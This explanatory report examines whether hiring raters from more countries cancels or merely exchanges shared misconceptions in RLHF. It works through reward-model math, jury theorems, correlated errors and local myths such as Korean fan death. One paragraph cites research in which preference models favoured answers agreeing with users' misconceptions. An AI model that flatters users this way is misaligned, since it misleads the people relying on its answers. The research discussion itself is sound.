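# Whether a more diverse rater pool cancels misconceptions or only exchanges them

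## How raters' beliefs enter a model's training

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to follow the ones it has received. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing and then adjust it so that its answers suit its users. For much of that adjustment, a company shows people two or more answers to the same question, asks which is better, and trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they picked. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually shortened to RLHF. Researchers refer to the people who compare the answers as annotators, labellers or crowdworkers, and this report uses "rater" for all of them.

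If many raters share a false belief, they can rate an answer that repeats it above one that corrects it, and training then rewards the false answer. One proposed remedy is to hire raters from more countries and communities, so that no single group's errors dominate. Judging this remedy requires knowing how a belief gets from a rater into a model.

### One comparison, from start to finish

Suppose a model is asked "Can you see the Great Wall of China from the Moon?" and produces two answers. Answer A is "Yes, the Wall is the only human-made structure visible from there." Answer B is "No, the Wall is thousands of kilometres long but only a few metres wide, far too narrow to make out at that distance." A rater who has heard since childhood that the Wall is visible from the Moon finds A correct and B oddly pedantic, and picks A. That choice is added to the preference data, a collection of raters'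 choices between answers to the same prompt.

The next step is a reward model, a second model that developers train on the preference data to predict which answer raters would choose. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the procedure for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system. Their reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). For each comparison, training reduces the quantity

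loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If A and B start with equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater picks A is one half and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The rater picked A, so the loss falls if A's score rises and B's drops, and the update moves both scores that way. The formula contains nothing about the Moon or the Wall. Its only input is which answer the rater chose. (OpenAI's raters in fact ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and the loss averages over them.)

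The error share, e, is the fraction of raters who would choose the false answer over the true one. With many raters, the false answer's score minus the true answer's approaches the log odds of that choice, log(e/(1 − e)), which minimises the expected loss. The false answer therefore scores higher only when e is above one half. It leads by about 0.85 when e is 70% and trails by about 0.41 when e is 40%.

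The language model is trained last. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting behaviour. In InstructGPT the weight on that penalty, β, was 0.02. Leaving aside an extra term used in some versions of the system, the ideal solution of this objective multiplies the model's initial odds of giving A rather than B by e^(gap/β). If raters split 51 to 49 in favour of the false answer, the gap is 0.04 and the odds of the model giving that answer grow about sevenfold under the formula. Real training stops well short of the ideal solution, and the reward model fits one function to tens of thousands of prompts, so no single comparison determines the result. Still, a narrow majority among raters can become a strong preference in the model.

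Two details of the InstructGPT project made it easier for raters' false beliefs to enter the model's training. To save money, the researchers had only one rater label most comparisons, so no other raters could outvote a mistaken one. During training, they also told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness, but they reversed these priorities for the final evaluations.

Raters sometimes choose a false answer over a true one. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), people chose between an answer that convincingly agreed with a user's misconception and one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. They preferred the agreeable answer a non-negligible fraction of the time, as did the preference model (another name for a reward model) behind Anthropic's Claude 2. The false answers were unusually persuasive, so the experiment is better evidence that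 raters can miss a falsehood than of how often they do. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) later re-examined three preference datasets and found a milder pattern. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often appeared where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The pressure towards agreement was local and varied with the subject and with how the data were collected.

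Human feedback seems to remove more falsehood than it adds, at least compared with a model trained to imitate internet text. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer wrongly, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, the model it started from. But feedback could still add falsehoods on the particular questions that most raters get wrong.

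### Values, ignorance and misconception

Two raters may disagree because they want different things. One may prefer a blunt answer and the other a gentle one, or only one may find a joke about religion harmless, and neither is mistaken. They may also disagree because a rater doesn't know the answer. Most people would be guessing if asked which of two answers gives the right boiling point of bromine. A rater may also hold a misconception, a definite false belief about a matter of fact, and confidently choose the wrong answer.

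In the data all three look the same, a click on A or on B, but they behave very differently as raters accumulate. Suppose that of 100 raters 80 have no idea and 20 know the answer. If the 80 guess at random, about 60 choose the true answer, and a larger sample makes its lead more secure. Now suppose that 60 hold a misconception and 40 know better. The false answer wins 60 to 40, and hiring more people from the same population only makes the reward model surer of it. (Real guessing is less tidy. People who don't know may lean towards the longer or more confident answer, and then ignorance has a direction too.)

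Survey researchers have known for sixty years that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this to raters. They sort ratings into genuine preferences, preferences that a rater constructs on the spot, artefacts of how the question is put, and "non-attitudes", which carry no signal. Their main test is whether a rater gives the same answer later or under a different wording. In their experiments on two datasets, filtering out highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

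Consistency checks should catch a good deal of ignorance, but they will not catch misconceptions. A rater who is certain that the Great Wall is visible from space will give the same answer next month and in any phrasing, so the misconception passes the check just as a well-formed preference would. Agreement between raters doesn't reveal misconceptions either, because people who share a false belief agree with each other.

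### What a rater's choice is supposed to be

Including everyone is a natural rule when raters are asked about values, but the arguments for it don't apply to facts. If the aim is to learn what people want from a model, leaving out half of them gives a wrong measurement. It is also fair that people who live with a system have some say in it. But whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon doesn't depend on who answers the question, and nobody is wronged when a model doesn't repeat their mistake. For questions of fact, a broader pool has to be justified by getting more answers right.

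In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) finds three possible reasons in the technical literature for a developer to defer to raters. Researchers usually leave these reasons unstated and often mix them together.

In the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers have time for. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and chose raters partly for their agreement with the researchers' labels. If raters are extensions of the designers, diversity has no particular value, and a designer who spots a rater's error can overrule it.

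In the evidence model, raters' judgements are independent evidence, either about some fact or about what a community believes and prefers. In the authority model, raters have the right to decide because they represent the public, as a "mini-legislature" would. Their selection must then be random and representative, because their only claim to authority is that they are a fair sample.

Coyne applies the evidence model to questions of factual accuracy, such as whether an AI model gives the correct medication dosage, and would choose raters for these questions by their knowledge of the domain. When raters hold a misconception, their judgments are misleading evidence, and one can't defend them as the public's decision, as one could under the authority model.

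A harder case in his scheme is whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. He grants that there is a fact of the matter but assigns the case to authority, because refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy. That seems defensible as long as one keeps two decisions separate, since a representative body may have standing to decide whether a model speaks on the subject but not to decide who won.

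When raters serve as witnesses, the value of diversity depends on the kind of question. Coyne mentions Condorcet's jury theorem, which explains why majorities of larger groups can be more reliable, and notes doubts that more raters always make for stronger evidence. He also points out that people in a given situation often see harms that outsiders miss. This second argument is strong for questions about harm and extends fairly well to local facts, since someone who lives in Dhaka is a better witness to how its buses work. It gives little reason to expect diversity to help with general knowledge, where no group is better placed to know the answer and the case for diversity has to rest on people making different mistakes.

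### Who the raters are

Raters have come from several countries since the early days of RLHF. In a survey of raters for OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), 45% of respondents were American and 30% Filipino. Ouyang and colleagues later hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% (about four people) were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, with single respondents from places such as Albania, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. About three quarters were under 35, nearly nine in ten had a university degree, and over 96% of the text they worked on was in English. A pool can span continents and still be narrow in age and education, which may affect people's beliefs as much as nationality does.

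The most detailed recent figures come from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an open dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA collected from over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. The breakdown by type of task suggests that the raters were less thoroughly mixed than these totals imply.

| Part of the dataset | Comparisons | Requirement for raters | Largest locations of raters |
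|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | No specialist requirement | US 57.3%, UK 16.9%, Canada 10.8% |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | Relevant degree | US 58.9%, UK 17.0%, Canada 10.2% |
| Code | 8,857 | Software engineering experience | US 25.3%, India 19.9%, Egypt 15.4% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | China 12.9%, South Korea 7.1%, Taiwan 6.0% |

The general questions, where everyday misconceptions are most likely to appear, went to a pool of raters that was 85% American, British and Canadian. Most of the international variety was in the coding and multilingual parts. The project also matched raters to languages, so Korean prompts went to people fluent in Korean. Although the dataset covers 77 countries, the raters for any one question did not necessarily come from a mix of them.

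Wang and colleagues had three to five raters judge each comparison and kept the three ratings that agreed most. If three of five raters share a misconception and the other two know better, this rule can delete the two correct ratings. The rule is a reasonable guard against carelessness, but it does not distinguish a careless rater from an informed minority. Other rules helped limit misconceptions. Raters could search the web to check claims, and they skipped requests for medical, legal or financial advice. Skipping these requests keeps lay errors about medicine out of the data, though it also leaves the reward model with less data on the subject.

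Outsiders know much less about the leading commercial models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose, including where their data workers live and how they are paid. The average total score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the topics companies were least open about. Outsiders' claims about which countries a frontier lab's raters come from in 2026 are therefore probably guesses.

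Another change in the work, the move to specialists, is easier to see. Wang and colleagues observed that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all still hiring human experts to judge answers, despite having the strongest models. A chemist is unlikely to share a lay error about chemistry but may hold ordinary beliefs about history or diet.

Feedback can also come from AI systems. Some datasets from 2023 used GPT-4 in place of human raters, and in Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model judges answers against written principles. Coyne notes that AI feedback is cheaper than human feedback and performs about as well on benchmarks, sometimes better. Human beliefs still enter the process through the writing the judging model was trained on. That writing can contain popular falsehoods that affect the model's judgments, and recruiting more diverse raters will not prevent this.

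Some rewards come from a program that checks whether a proof step is valid, code passes its tests, or a sum is right, so raters' opinions play no part in them. Developers have used such rewards for mathematics, logic and competitive programming. A program could in principle also check answers to short factual questions, but someone has to write the answer key, and a long answer on an open topic contains many claims that no key covers.

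Raters' lay beliefs therefore affect less of a model's training than they did in 2022, but the effect is not trivial. They matter most in open-ended answers to everyday questions about food, weather, animals, history or how the body works, where an otherwise pleasant reply contains one wrong sentence. Nobody has assigned an expert to these answers, no program can check them, and the rater feels too sure to look up the claim.

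### Offsetting errors or replacing them

In a 2022 passage that Coyne quotes, Anthropic's researchers hoped that data diversity and the "wisdom of the crowd" would serve about as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Applied to misconceptions, this hope assumes that people from different places are wrong about different things, so the mistaken raters on any given question would be a minority and the others would outvote them. Pooling would then cancel the misconception by bringing the share of mistaken raters below one half, so that the true answer earns more reward.

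New raters may bring false beliefs of their own. A pool that stops rewarding one country's folklore may start rewarding another's, on questions the original raters would have got right, so the total amount of error may not fall. New raters also won't help with a false belief that is as common among them as among the original raters.

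## When pooling groups cancels, exchanges or adds false beliefs

What a mixed pool does to a false belief depends on how common the belief is in each group of raters and on how large each group is. The pool's error share is a weighted average,

E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₖeₖ,

where w is a group's share of the pool and e is its own error share. The false answer earns more reward whenever E is above one half.

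The share of a mixed pool that holds a false belief always lies between the lowest and highest shares among its groups. Mixing groups therefore can't cancel a false belief that most people in every group hold, or create a majority for one that most people in every group reject. Recruiting from more places can change the majority answer only on questions that some groups mostly get right and others mostly get wrong.

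### Two groups, each with a myth

Suppose that 80% of group A and 10% of everyone else hold a false belief. If A makes up a share w of the pool, the share of the pool that holds the belief is 0.8w + 0.1(1 − w), which exceeds one half when w is above 4/7, or about 57%. If A makes up between 50% and 57% of the pool, it is a majority, but most raters still don't hold the false belief.

Some real pools are close to that line. Wang and colleagues report that 57.3% of the raters for the general part of HelpSteer3-Preference were in the United States. If 80% of those raters and 10% of the others held a false belief, its error share in the pool would be 50.1%. If 30% of the British and Canadian raters held it, instead of 10%, the error share would be about 56%.

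In the next example, group B also has a myth, on a different question from A's, and 80% of B and 10% of A believe it. The table shows the error share for each myth as the mix of groups changes. It also shows the results when 95% of a myth's own group believes it.

| Pool (A/B) | Error shares, 80% at home | Myths that win | Error shares, 95% at home | Myths that win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 80% and 10% | A's | 95% and 10% | A's |
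| 70/30 | 59% and 31% | A's | 69.5% and 35.5% | A's |
| 50/50 | 45% and 45% | Neither | 52.5% and 52.5% | Both |
| 30/70 | 31% and 59% | B's | 35.5% and 69.5% | B's |

With the 80% myths, a developer who starts with only A's raters and then draws 30% of the pool from B has a more diverse pool that still rewards the same false answer. Raising B's share to 70% exchanges A's myth for B's. Both myths lose only when A's share is between about 43% and 57%.

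The two error shares add up to 90% in every row for the 80% myths and 105% in every row for the 95% myths, so mixing the groups only moves error from one question to the other. This can still help because only the majority on each question matters. Neither myth wins if 45% of raters believe each, but one wins if 80% believe it and 10% believe the other. With two equal groups, both myths lose if the share of believers in a myth's home group and the share in the other group add up to less than 100%. At 95% and 10% they add up to 105%, so the 50/50 pool rewards two false beliefs, whereas a pool of A alone would reward one.

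Adding more groups can fix this. Suppose there are k equal groups, each with its own myth, which a share a of that group and a share b of every other group believe. The error share on each question is then (a + (k − 1)b)/k. A third group lowers the error share on the 95% myths from 52.5% to 38.3%, and as k grows the error share approaches b. The best case for a very broad pool therefore assumes that people outside each group usually choose the true answer. If many of them have never heard of the topic and guess, b could be 45%, and even ten equal groups would only lower the error share on a 95% myth to 50%, a tie.

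A and B also have the same number of myths in these examples. If A had thirty and B had ten, moving from an A majority to a B majority would be a good exchange, at least if the myths were equally harmful. Counting false beliefs doesn't measure their harm, and one about a medicine does more damage than one about a monument.

### From a majority to a reward

The size of the majority matters as well, because it sets how strongly training favours the winner. In the Bradley-Terry model, the standard formula for paired choices on which reward models usually rest, the truth's lead is the log odds given earlier with the sign reversed (e here is the error share of the whole pool):

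margin for the truth = ln((1 − e)/e).

At an error share of 45% the margin is about 0.20.

Training the language model then magnifies this margin by an amount that depends on β, the weight of the drift penalty. It maximizes the average of r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so this expression has the same value for every answer. Equating its values for the true and false answers gives the rule stated earlier, that training multiplies the odds of the true answer by exp(margin/β).

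With β = 0.1 and a margin of 0.20, the factor is about 7.4. Because the logarithm and the exponential partly cancel, the factor is the raters' odds, 55 to 45, raised to the power 1/β, which is 10. An error share of 31% multiplies the odds of the truth by about 3,000. An error share of 52.5% cuts them to a little over a third of their original value, and 59% cuts them to about a fortieth.

The result also depends on how often the model gave the true answer at the start. If the odds of the true answer are multiplied by 7.4, a model that began by giving it half the time ends up giving it 88% of the time, while a model that began by repeating the myth 19 times out of 20 ends up giving the true answer 28% of the time. A pool can therefore cancel a misconception, in the sense that the true answer earns more reward than the myth, and still leave a model that usually repeats the myth.

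All this assumes ideal conditions. For the reward model, *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explicitly assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, and a learned function that can give any answer any score. Real preference data contain few comparisons for any one claim, often with a single rater each. In the 50/50 pool, a single rater picks the false answer 45% of the time. The majority of five raters is wrong 41% of the time, and the majority of 101 is still wrong about 16% of the time. Bringing that below one in a thousand would take about 950 independent votes, or roughly 1,400 by the more cautious standard bound that *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) applies to voters who are right 55% of the time. A developer is unlikely to collect that many votes on one claim. When the majority is narrow, then, which answer the data favour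 on a particular claim is partly luck.

The other departure from the ideal is that the reward model fits one function to all the prompts, so raters' choices on one question affect its scores on others. A general preference for longer or more confident answers could easily outweigh a margin of 0.20. But generalisation could also help. On the many questions where raters know the truth, they may reward answers that correct a mistake and give a reason. The reward model may then score such answers higher on the few questions where raters don't know the truth.

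### Three or more answers

Developers often collect several answers to a prompt, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and then an error share below one half no longer settles which answer scores highest. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under the idealisation above, pooled preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count. The name comes from a voting rule that credits candidates for every place they take in a voter's ranking. In their definition, the Borda count of answer a is

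BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ p(a, b),

where A is the set of answers, the sum runs over every b in A, and p(a, b) is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers a to b. Answer a gets a higher learned score than answer b exactly when its Borda count is higher.

When the loss is at its minimum, the total wins that the reward model predicts for each answer across its opponents match that answer's wins in the data, apart from the effect of a small term that keeps scores from growing without limit. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so ranking the answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by total wins.

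Siththaranjan and colleagues derived this for any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input. They imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Answers about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, lose most comparisons, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which harms the students who need it. A rater's country is hidden context in the same way. The reward model learns how often an answer won, but its input doesn't show which choices came from the one group with a misconception about the subject.

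Borda counting can favour the truth even when few raters believe it, if the others are split between two rival myths. Suppose that 45% of raters rank myth 1 first, then the truth, then myth 2. Another 45% rank myth 2 first, then the truth, then myth 1. The remaining 10% put the truth first and split evenly over the myths. If each rater named only a favourite, the truth would come last with 10%. When full rankings are compared, the truth beats myth 1 by 55 to 45, because everyone except myth 1's believers prefers it, and it beats myth 2 by the same margin. The truth wins 55% of its comparisons on average, and each myth wins 47.5%. The truth therefore gets the highest score, ahead by the same 0.20 as in the two-answer case.

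This result holds only if the believers in each myth make the truth their second choice, finding it more plausible than the other myth. They may not if the myths are similar. For example, someone who thinks wet hair causes colds may find it easier to believe that draughts cause them than that neither does. If all the believers put the truth last, it wins only 10% of its comparisons, and mixing the groups achieves nothing.

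Borda counting can also reward a myth that most raters reject. For example, a question might have one true answer, one that repeats the myth in good prose and one that repeats it clumsily. The 55% of raters who know the truth rank the true answer first, then the well-written myth, then the clumsy one. The other 45% rank the well-written myth first, the clumsy one second and the true answer last. The true answer beats each version of the myth by 55 to 45. But every rater prefers the well-written myth to the clumsy one, so its average win rate is 72.5% against the true answer's 55%, and its score is about 0.53 higher. This could happen in practice because the model under training writes the answers, and a model that repeats a myth will tend to produce several versions of it. How much it matters depends on which pairs raters see and on what the reward model has learned about good writing from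 other prompts.

### Condorcet's theorem and shared causes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem on when larger crowds are more reliable. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) states it for an odd number of jurors who vote independently, each with the same probability p of being correct. If p is above one half, the probability that the majority is correct rises towards 1 as the jury grows. Aksu's version also includes the opposite case, where p is below one half and that probability falls towards 0. For a pool of raters answering one question, p is one minus the error share.

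Jurors needn't be equally competent. Arrhenius and Markström cite later results in which an average competence above one half is enough, so a mixed pool can satisfy the theorem even if one of its groups is mostly wrong. By a related theorem, among juries with the same average competence, the one whose members are equally competent has the lowest chance of a correct majority. For example, three jurors who are each right 70% of the time reach the correct verdict 78% of the time. Two who are always right and one who is right 10% of the time also average 70%, but their majority is always right. Arrhenius and Markström say it is misleading to read this as a benefit of diversity, and they are surely correct, since the two perfect jurors form a correct majority however the third votes.

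Independence is the harder condition to meet. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, point out that any common cause of people's votes can make the votes dependent, even if the people never talk to each other. Jurors see the same witnesses, and the hot room they share may make them all less attentive. Raters have often used the same schoolbooks and may check their answers on the same website.

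Dietrich and Spiekermann consider a single decision with all the common causes of the votes held fixed. In their example, an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on the security footage. Given that footage, the jurors' votes may well be independent, but each juror is more likely than not to be wrong, and gets it right mainly by not paying attention. Across all trials, jurors are usually right, but their votes are dependent because the same footage misleads all the jurors in a case. Condorcet's jury theorem requires both independence and competence, and no single description of the situation provides both.

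Raters may choose the true answer 85% of the time across a preference dataset, but a misconception can make 80% of them wrong on a particular question. High average accuracy therefore does not make a larger pool nearly infallible. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) proved that as a group with shared evidence grows, the probability of a correct majority converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is typically below 1. Aksu proved a general version for any shared cause. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that circumstances push the average voter's accuracy below one half.

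Larger groups still help on the other questions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) summarise their theorem as "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". The theorem assumes that people lean towards competence so that, for example, questions they get right 70% of the time are at least as common as questions they get right 30% of the time.

Some theorists doubt that people can be systematically worse than chance, since anyone who noticed this could do better by reversing every answer. That argument is reasonable for whole categories of question, but it doesn't help with misconceptions. A rater who is right about most things has no reason to reverse any particular answer, and a developer who knew which answers to reverse would already know the right answers and wouldn't need the raters.

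Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, asked 105 students at the University of São Paulo how many sweets were in a jar. The jar held 636, and the average guess was 531. They then drew random subgroups from the guesses. Groups of five had the best chance of coming within 5% of the right number, at 14%, while groups of twenty or more did worse than a single student picked at random. The larger groups did worse because their averages were usually closer to the average of all the guesses, which was too low. When 139 students estimated the length of a strip of paper, the average was off by less than 2%, and larger groups did better. The same students then guessed, on average, that a 784-page book had 561 pages.

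Nobre and Fontanari also found almost no correlation between the variety of guesses and the accuracy of their average. More variety need not reduce the crowd's error, because people whose guesses are more spread out may also be further off individually. This is consistent with the algebraic identity that advocates of diversity sometimes cite, in which the crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the guesses. The estimates came from students at one university, so the experiments don't test a pool from many countries, but they show how much error can remain after averaging has removed the noise.

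The developer can also introduce common causes. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe results by Boland on voters who consult an opinion leader. If each voter follows the leader with a fixed probability, and otherwise votes alone and is right with probability p, the majority of a large group is reliable only while the probability of following is below 1 − 1/(2p), which is 37.5% when p = 0.8. A large pool of such raters would therefore reach the wrong answer if four in ten copied the same wrong web page or the same wrong chatbot answer, whatever countries they live in.

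Screening raters may have a similar effect. In *Can individual subjective confidence in training questions predict group performance*, Shirasuna, Honda and colleagues (2023) simulated groups chosen in different ways, using answers from about 300 people on a Japanese crowdsourcing site. People who were very confident on one question tended to agree with each other more on the remaining questions. Groups of these people generally did well, but sometimes did much worse on new questions than on the one used to select them. Developers who choose raters for their agreement with a reference set may also narrow the range of mistakes.

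### How many independent voters a crowd is worth

An early treatment of dependent votes in political science is Ladha's *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (1991), which appeared in a journal the following year. Arrhenius and Markström restate its main result. Let p be the average competence of n voters, let d = n(p − 1/2) be the expected number of correct votes beyond half, and let σ² be the variance of the number of correct votes. Then the majority is correct with probability at least

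d² / (σ² + d²).

Positive correlation between votes weakens the guarantee by raising σ², and negative correlation strengthens it. According to the summary in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), Ladha also showed that negative dependence across groups can make a majority more accurate even when some voters are poorly informed. This is the best theoretical support for mixing populations, because a group that tends to be right where another is wrong can be worth including even if it knows less overall.

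The usual way to express the loss from correlation is an effective number of voters. If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, the variance of the share of correct votes is p(1 − p)/n multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Asking how many independent voters would have the same variance gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which approaches 1/ρ as n grows. Aksu's example is a correlation of 0.1, at which a committee of a thousand has a vote share no steadier than that of about ten independent voters.

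The myths of groups A and B show what we can and can't learn from this number. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, A has a local myth about ten, B has one about another ten, and neither has one about the remaining eighty. Raters choose the false answer 10% of the time except on their own group's myths. The table gives the number of questions that a very large majority would get right, the correlation between two randomly chosen raters' results across the 100 questions, and the largest effective number a pool of that kind could reach.

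| Believers at home | Pool | Questions right | Correlation | Largest effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | A only | 90 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| 80% | Half A, half B | 100 | 0.14 | 7.2 |
| 95% | A only | 90 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| 95% | Half A, half B | 80 | 0.19 | 5.2 |

With the 80% myths, mixing does everything its supporters hope for. The average rater is no better than before, right 83% of the time in both pools, but mistakes coincide less and the majority goes from 90 correct answers to all 100. With the 95% myths, the correlation also falls by more than half and the effective number more than doubles, yet the majority gets twice as many questions wrong. Ladha's guarantee for a very large pool improves too, from 60% to 77%, while the true figure drops from 90% to 80%. (The guarantee still holds. It just leaves a lot of room above it.)

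A developer who measured the correlation between raters before and after recruiting abroad could see it fall and wrongly conclude that the pool had become more truthful. The effective number measures how much the vote share varies, but whether a misconception wins the vote depends on which side of one half the share is on. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* points out more generally that different patterns of dependence with the same pairwise correlations can produce very different majority accuracies. Kaniovski (2008) also found that, with positive correlation, enlarging a jury can make it worse up to a certain size and better beyond it.

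*When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) concludes that the best person to add to a crowd is often the one whose judgements differ most from the others', even if that person is somewhat less skilled. But it defines a crowd as wise if its combined estimate has a smaller expected error than that of a randomly chosen member, and it notes that a biased crowd can pass this test without being accurate. A reward model could likewise do better than a randomly chosen rater and still reproduce a misconception they share.

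Researchers have also applied the effective number to AI judges, which some developers use in place of people. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language models from seven families were equivalent to about two independent votes, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best single member on any dataset. Using models from different makers evidently doesn't guarantee different mistakes. But the study treated the majority label of 100 human annotators as correct, so it can't detect errors that the models share with most people. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that the formula describes an average of standardised errors. It gives the variance of the ordinary average directly only if all the judges' errors have equal variance, a condition that raters from groups with very different error rates won't meet exactly.

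A developer might do better to spend the money on fewer raters with more time. Arrhenius and Markström modelled people who begin at 50% accuracy and improve steadily as they study a question. Three people sharing one person's time did worse than that person alone unless they learned more than twice as fast, and they did better for every total amount of time only if they learned more than three times as fast. The model doesn't cover raters with a misconception, who begin below 50%, and extra time helps them little if they see no reason to check their answer.

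In theory, large, varied pools can succeed. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proved that a suitable voting rule still converges on the truth when voters are substantially correlated, provided the average covariance between them becomes small as the population grows. Adding groups whose mistakes are unrelated achieves this, but adding more people from the same two groups doesn't. This is why the 95% myths prevailed in a pool of two groups but not in a pool of three.

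### When each language has its own raters

So far we have assumed that any rater in the pool could see any question. When a project matches raters to the language of the prompt, as HelpSteer3-Preference did, the shares w in the error-share formula must describe the raters who see a particular prompt, not the whole workforce.

Suppose that groups A and B speak different languages and each supplies half of the raters. Overall, this is the 50/50 pool, with an error share of 45% on A's myth. But when a user asks in A's language, only A's speakers judge the answers, and 80% of them choose the myth. In B's language, only 10% of raters do. If the reward model treats the two languages separately, it scores the myth 1.39 higher than the truth in A's language and 2.20 lower in B's. A's speakers then get their own misconception back, while the correct answer goes to users who write in B's language and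 may never have thought to ask the question.

A reward model probably transfers some of what it learns from one language to another, which could restore part of the mixing. If it treated the claim identically in both languages and was trained on equal numbers of comparisons in each, it would fit the pooled error share of 45% and narrowly favor the truth. But equal numbers are unlikely, because people mostly ask about a local belief where it is common. If nine tenths of the comparisons on the subject were in A's language, the error share would be 73% even with complete transfer between languages.

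This matters more for some languages than for others. Spanish or Arabic prompts can go to raters in many countries, so the pool for either language need not share one country's beliefs. For a language spoken mainly in one country, nearly all the available raters may have grown up with the same myths. A developer could translate factual prompts and have raters elsewhere judge them too, which would mix the pools. But those raters would be much less likely to know the answers to questions about local streets, laws or customs.

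## False beliefs confined to one country or community

Many South Koreans grew up hearing that a person who sleeps in a closed room with an electric fan running may die. Fans don't use up the oxygen in a room or chill sleepers to death, and few people outside East Asia have heard of this belief, known as fan death. Koreans would make up a small part of any worldwide rater pool, so the other raters could outvote them. But raters who have never heard of fan death haven't already rejected it, so their votes depend on what they make of the claim when they first see it.

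### Kinds of local misconception

Most of what journalists and folklorists have recorded about fan death is anecdote. In PRI's *Why every Korean kid knows not keep fan over night* (2014), a writer raised in California recalls that their Korean parents never let them sleep with a fan on, and that other people reacted to the story with "total confusion". *Beware killer electric fans*, in Maclean's, reported that South Korean newspapers and a government agency had named fans as a cause of death. A radio report from Seoul on Connecticut Public (2015) said that many older South Koreans never sleep with a fan on. In *Korean Fan Death*, from the USC Digital Folklore Archives, a student says that everyone treats the story as a joke, and that her mother doesn't believe it but still tells her to turn the fan off.

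These accounts make it clear that the warning is familiar in Korea, but not how many Koreans would choose a false answer about it. A quiz by Kim and Lee (2025), in *Nunchi-Bench*, has the same limit. They were building a test of how language models handle Korean superstitions, and to find well-known ones they asked 33 Koreans in their twenties to fill in missing words. All 33 could complete the sentence about the fan. But English speakers can complete the saying about a broken mirror and seven years of bad luck without being afraid of mirrors. (Only 12% could complete a saying about touching a butterfly and going blind, so some local superstitions are obscure even at home.)

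Pollsters have measured another Korean belief, that blood type determines personality. According to The Jakarta Post's *Stereotyping personalities by blood type* (2018), the theory describes people with type A as diligent but anxious and people with type B as cheerful but forgetful, and 58% of respondents to a 2017 Gallup Korea poll believed it to some degree. The Star's *Nearly six in 10 S. Koreans associate blood type with personality* (2023) reports 57% in a later Gallup poll of 1,501 adults, so the belief had barely declined in six years.

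Scientists haven't established a link between blood type and personality. Tsuchimine, Saruwatari and colleagues (2015), in *ABO Blood Type and Personality Traits in Healthy Japanese Subjects*, say there is no consensus that one exists, although they found a difference in persistence among 1,427 Japanese volunteers. Even if that finding holds up, it falls far short of showing that each blood type has its own distinct character.

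According to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2011), the blood-type theory began in Japan and reached South Korea in the late 1990s. Adding Japanese raters to a Korean pool might therefore dilute the belief very little. The evidence is thinner for countries further away. A Korean blogger translated in Global Voices' *Korea* (2007) remarked that most Westerners don't know their own blood type. If so, most of them have probably never considered whether it affects their character.

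International surveys have a practical reason to leave out false beliefs confined to one country, since most respondents wouldn't recognise them. *Prevalence of Misinformation and Factchecks on the COVID-19 Pandemic in 35 Countries* started with more than 200 claims examined by fact-checkers in China, then dropped those on local topics and asked about eleven of the rest. That was sensible for its purpose, but a survey built this way can't show how people judge false beliefs local to another country.

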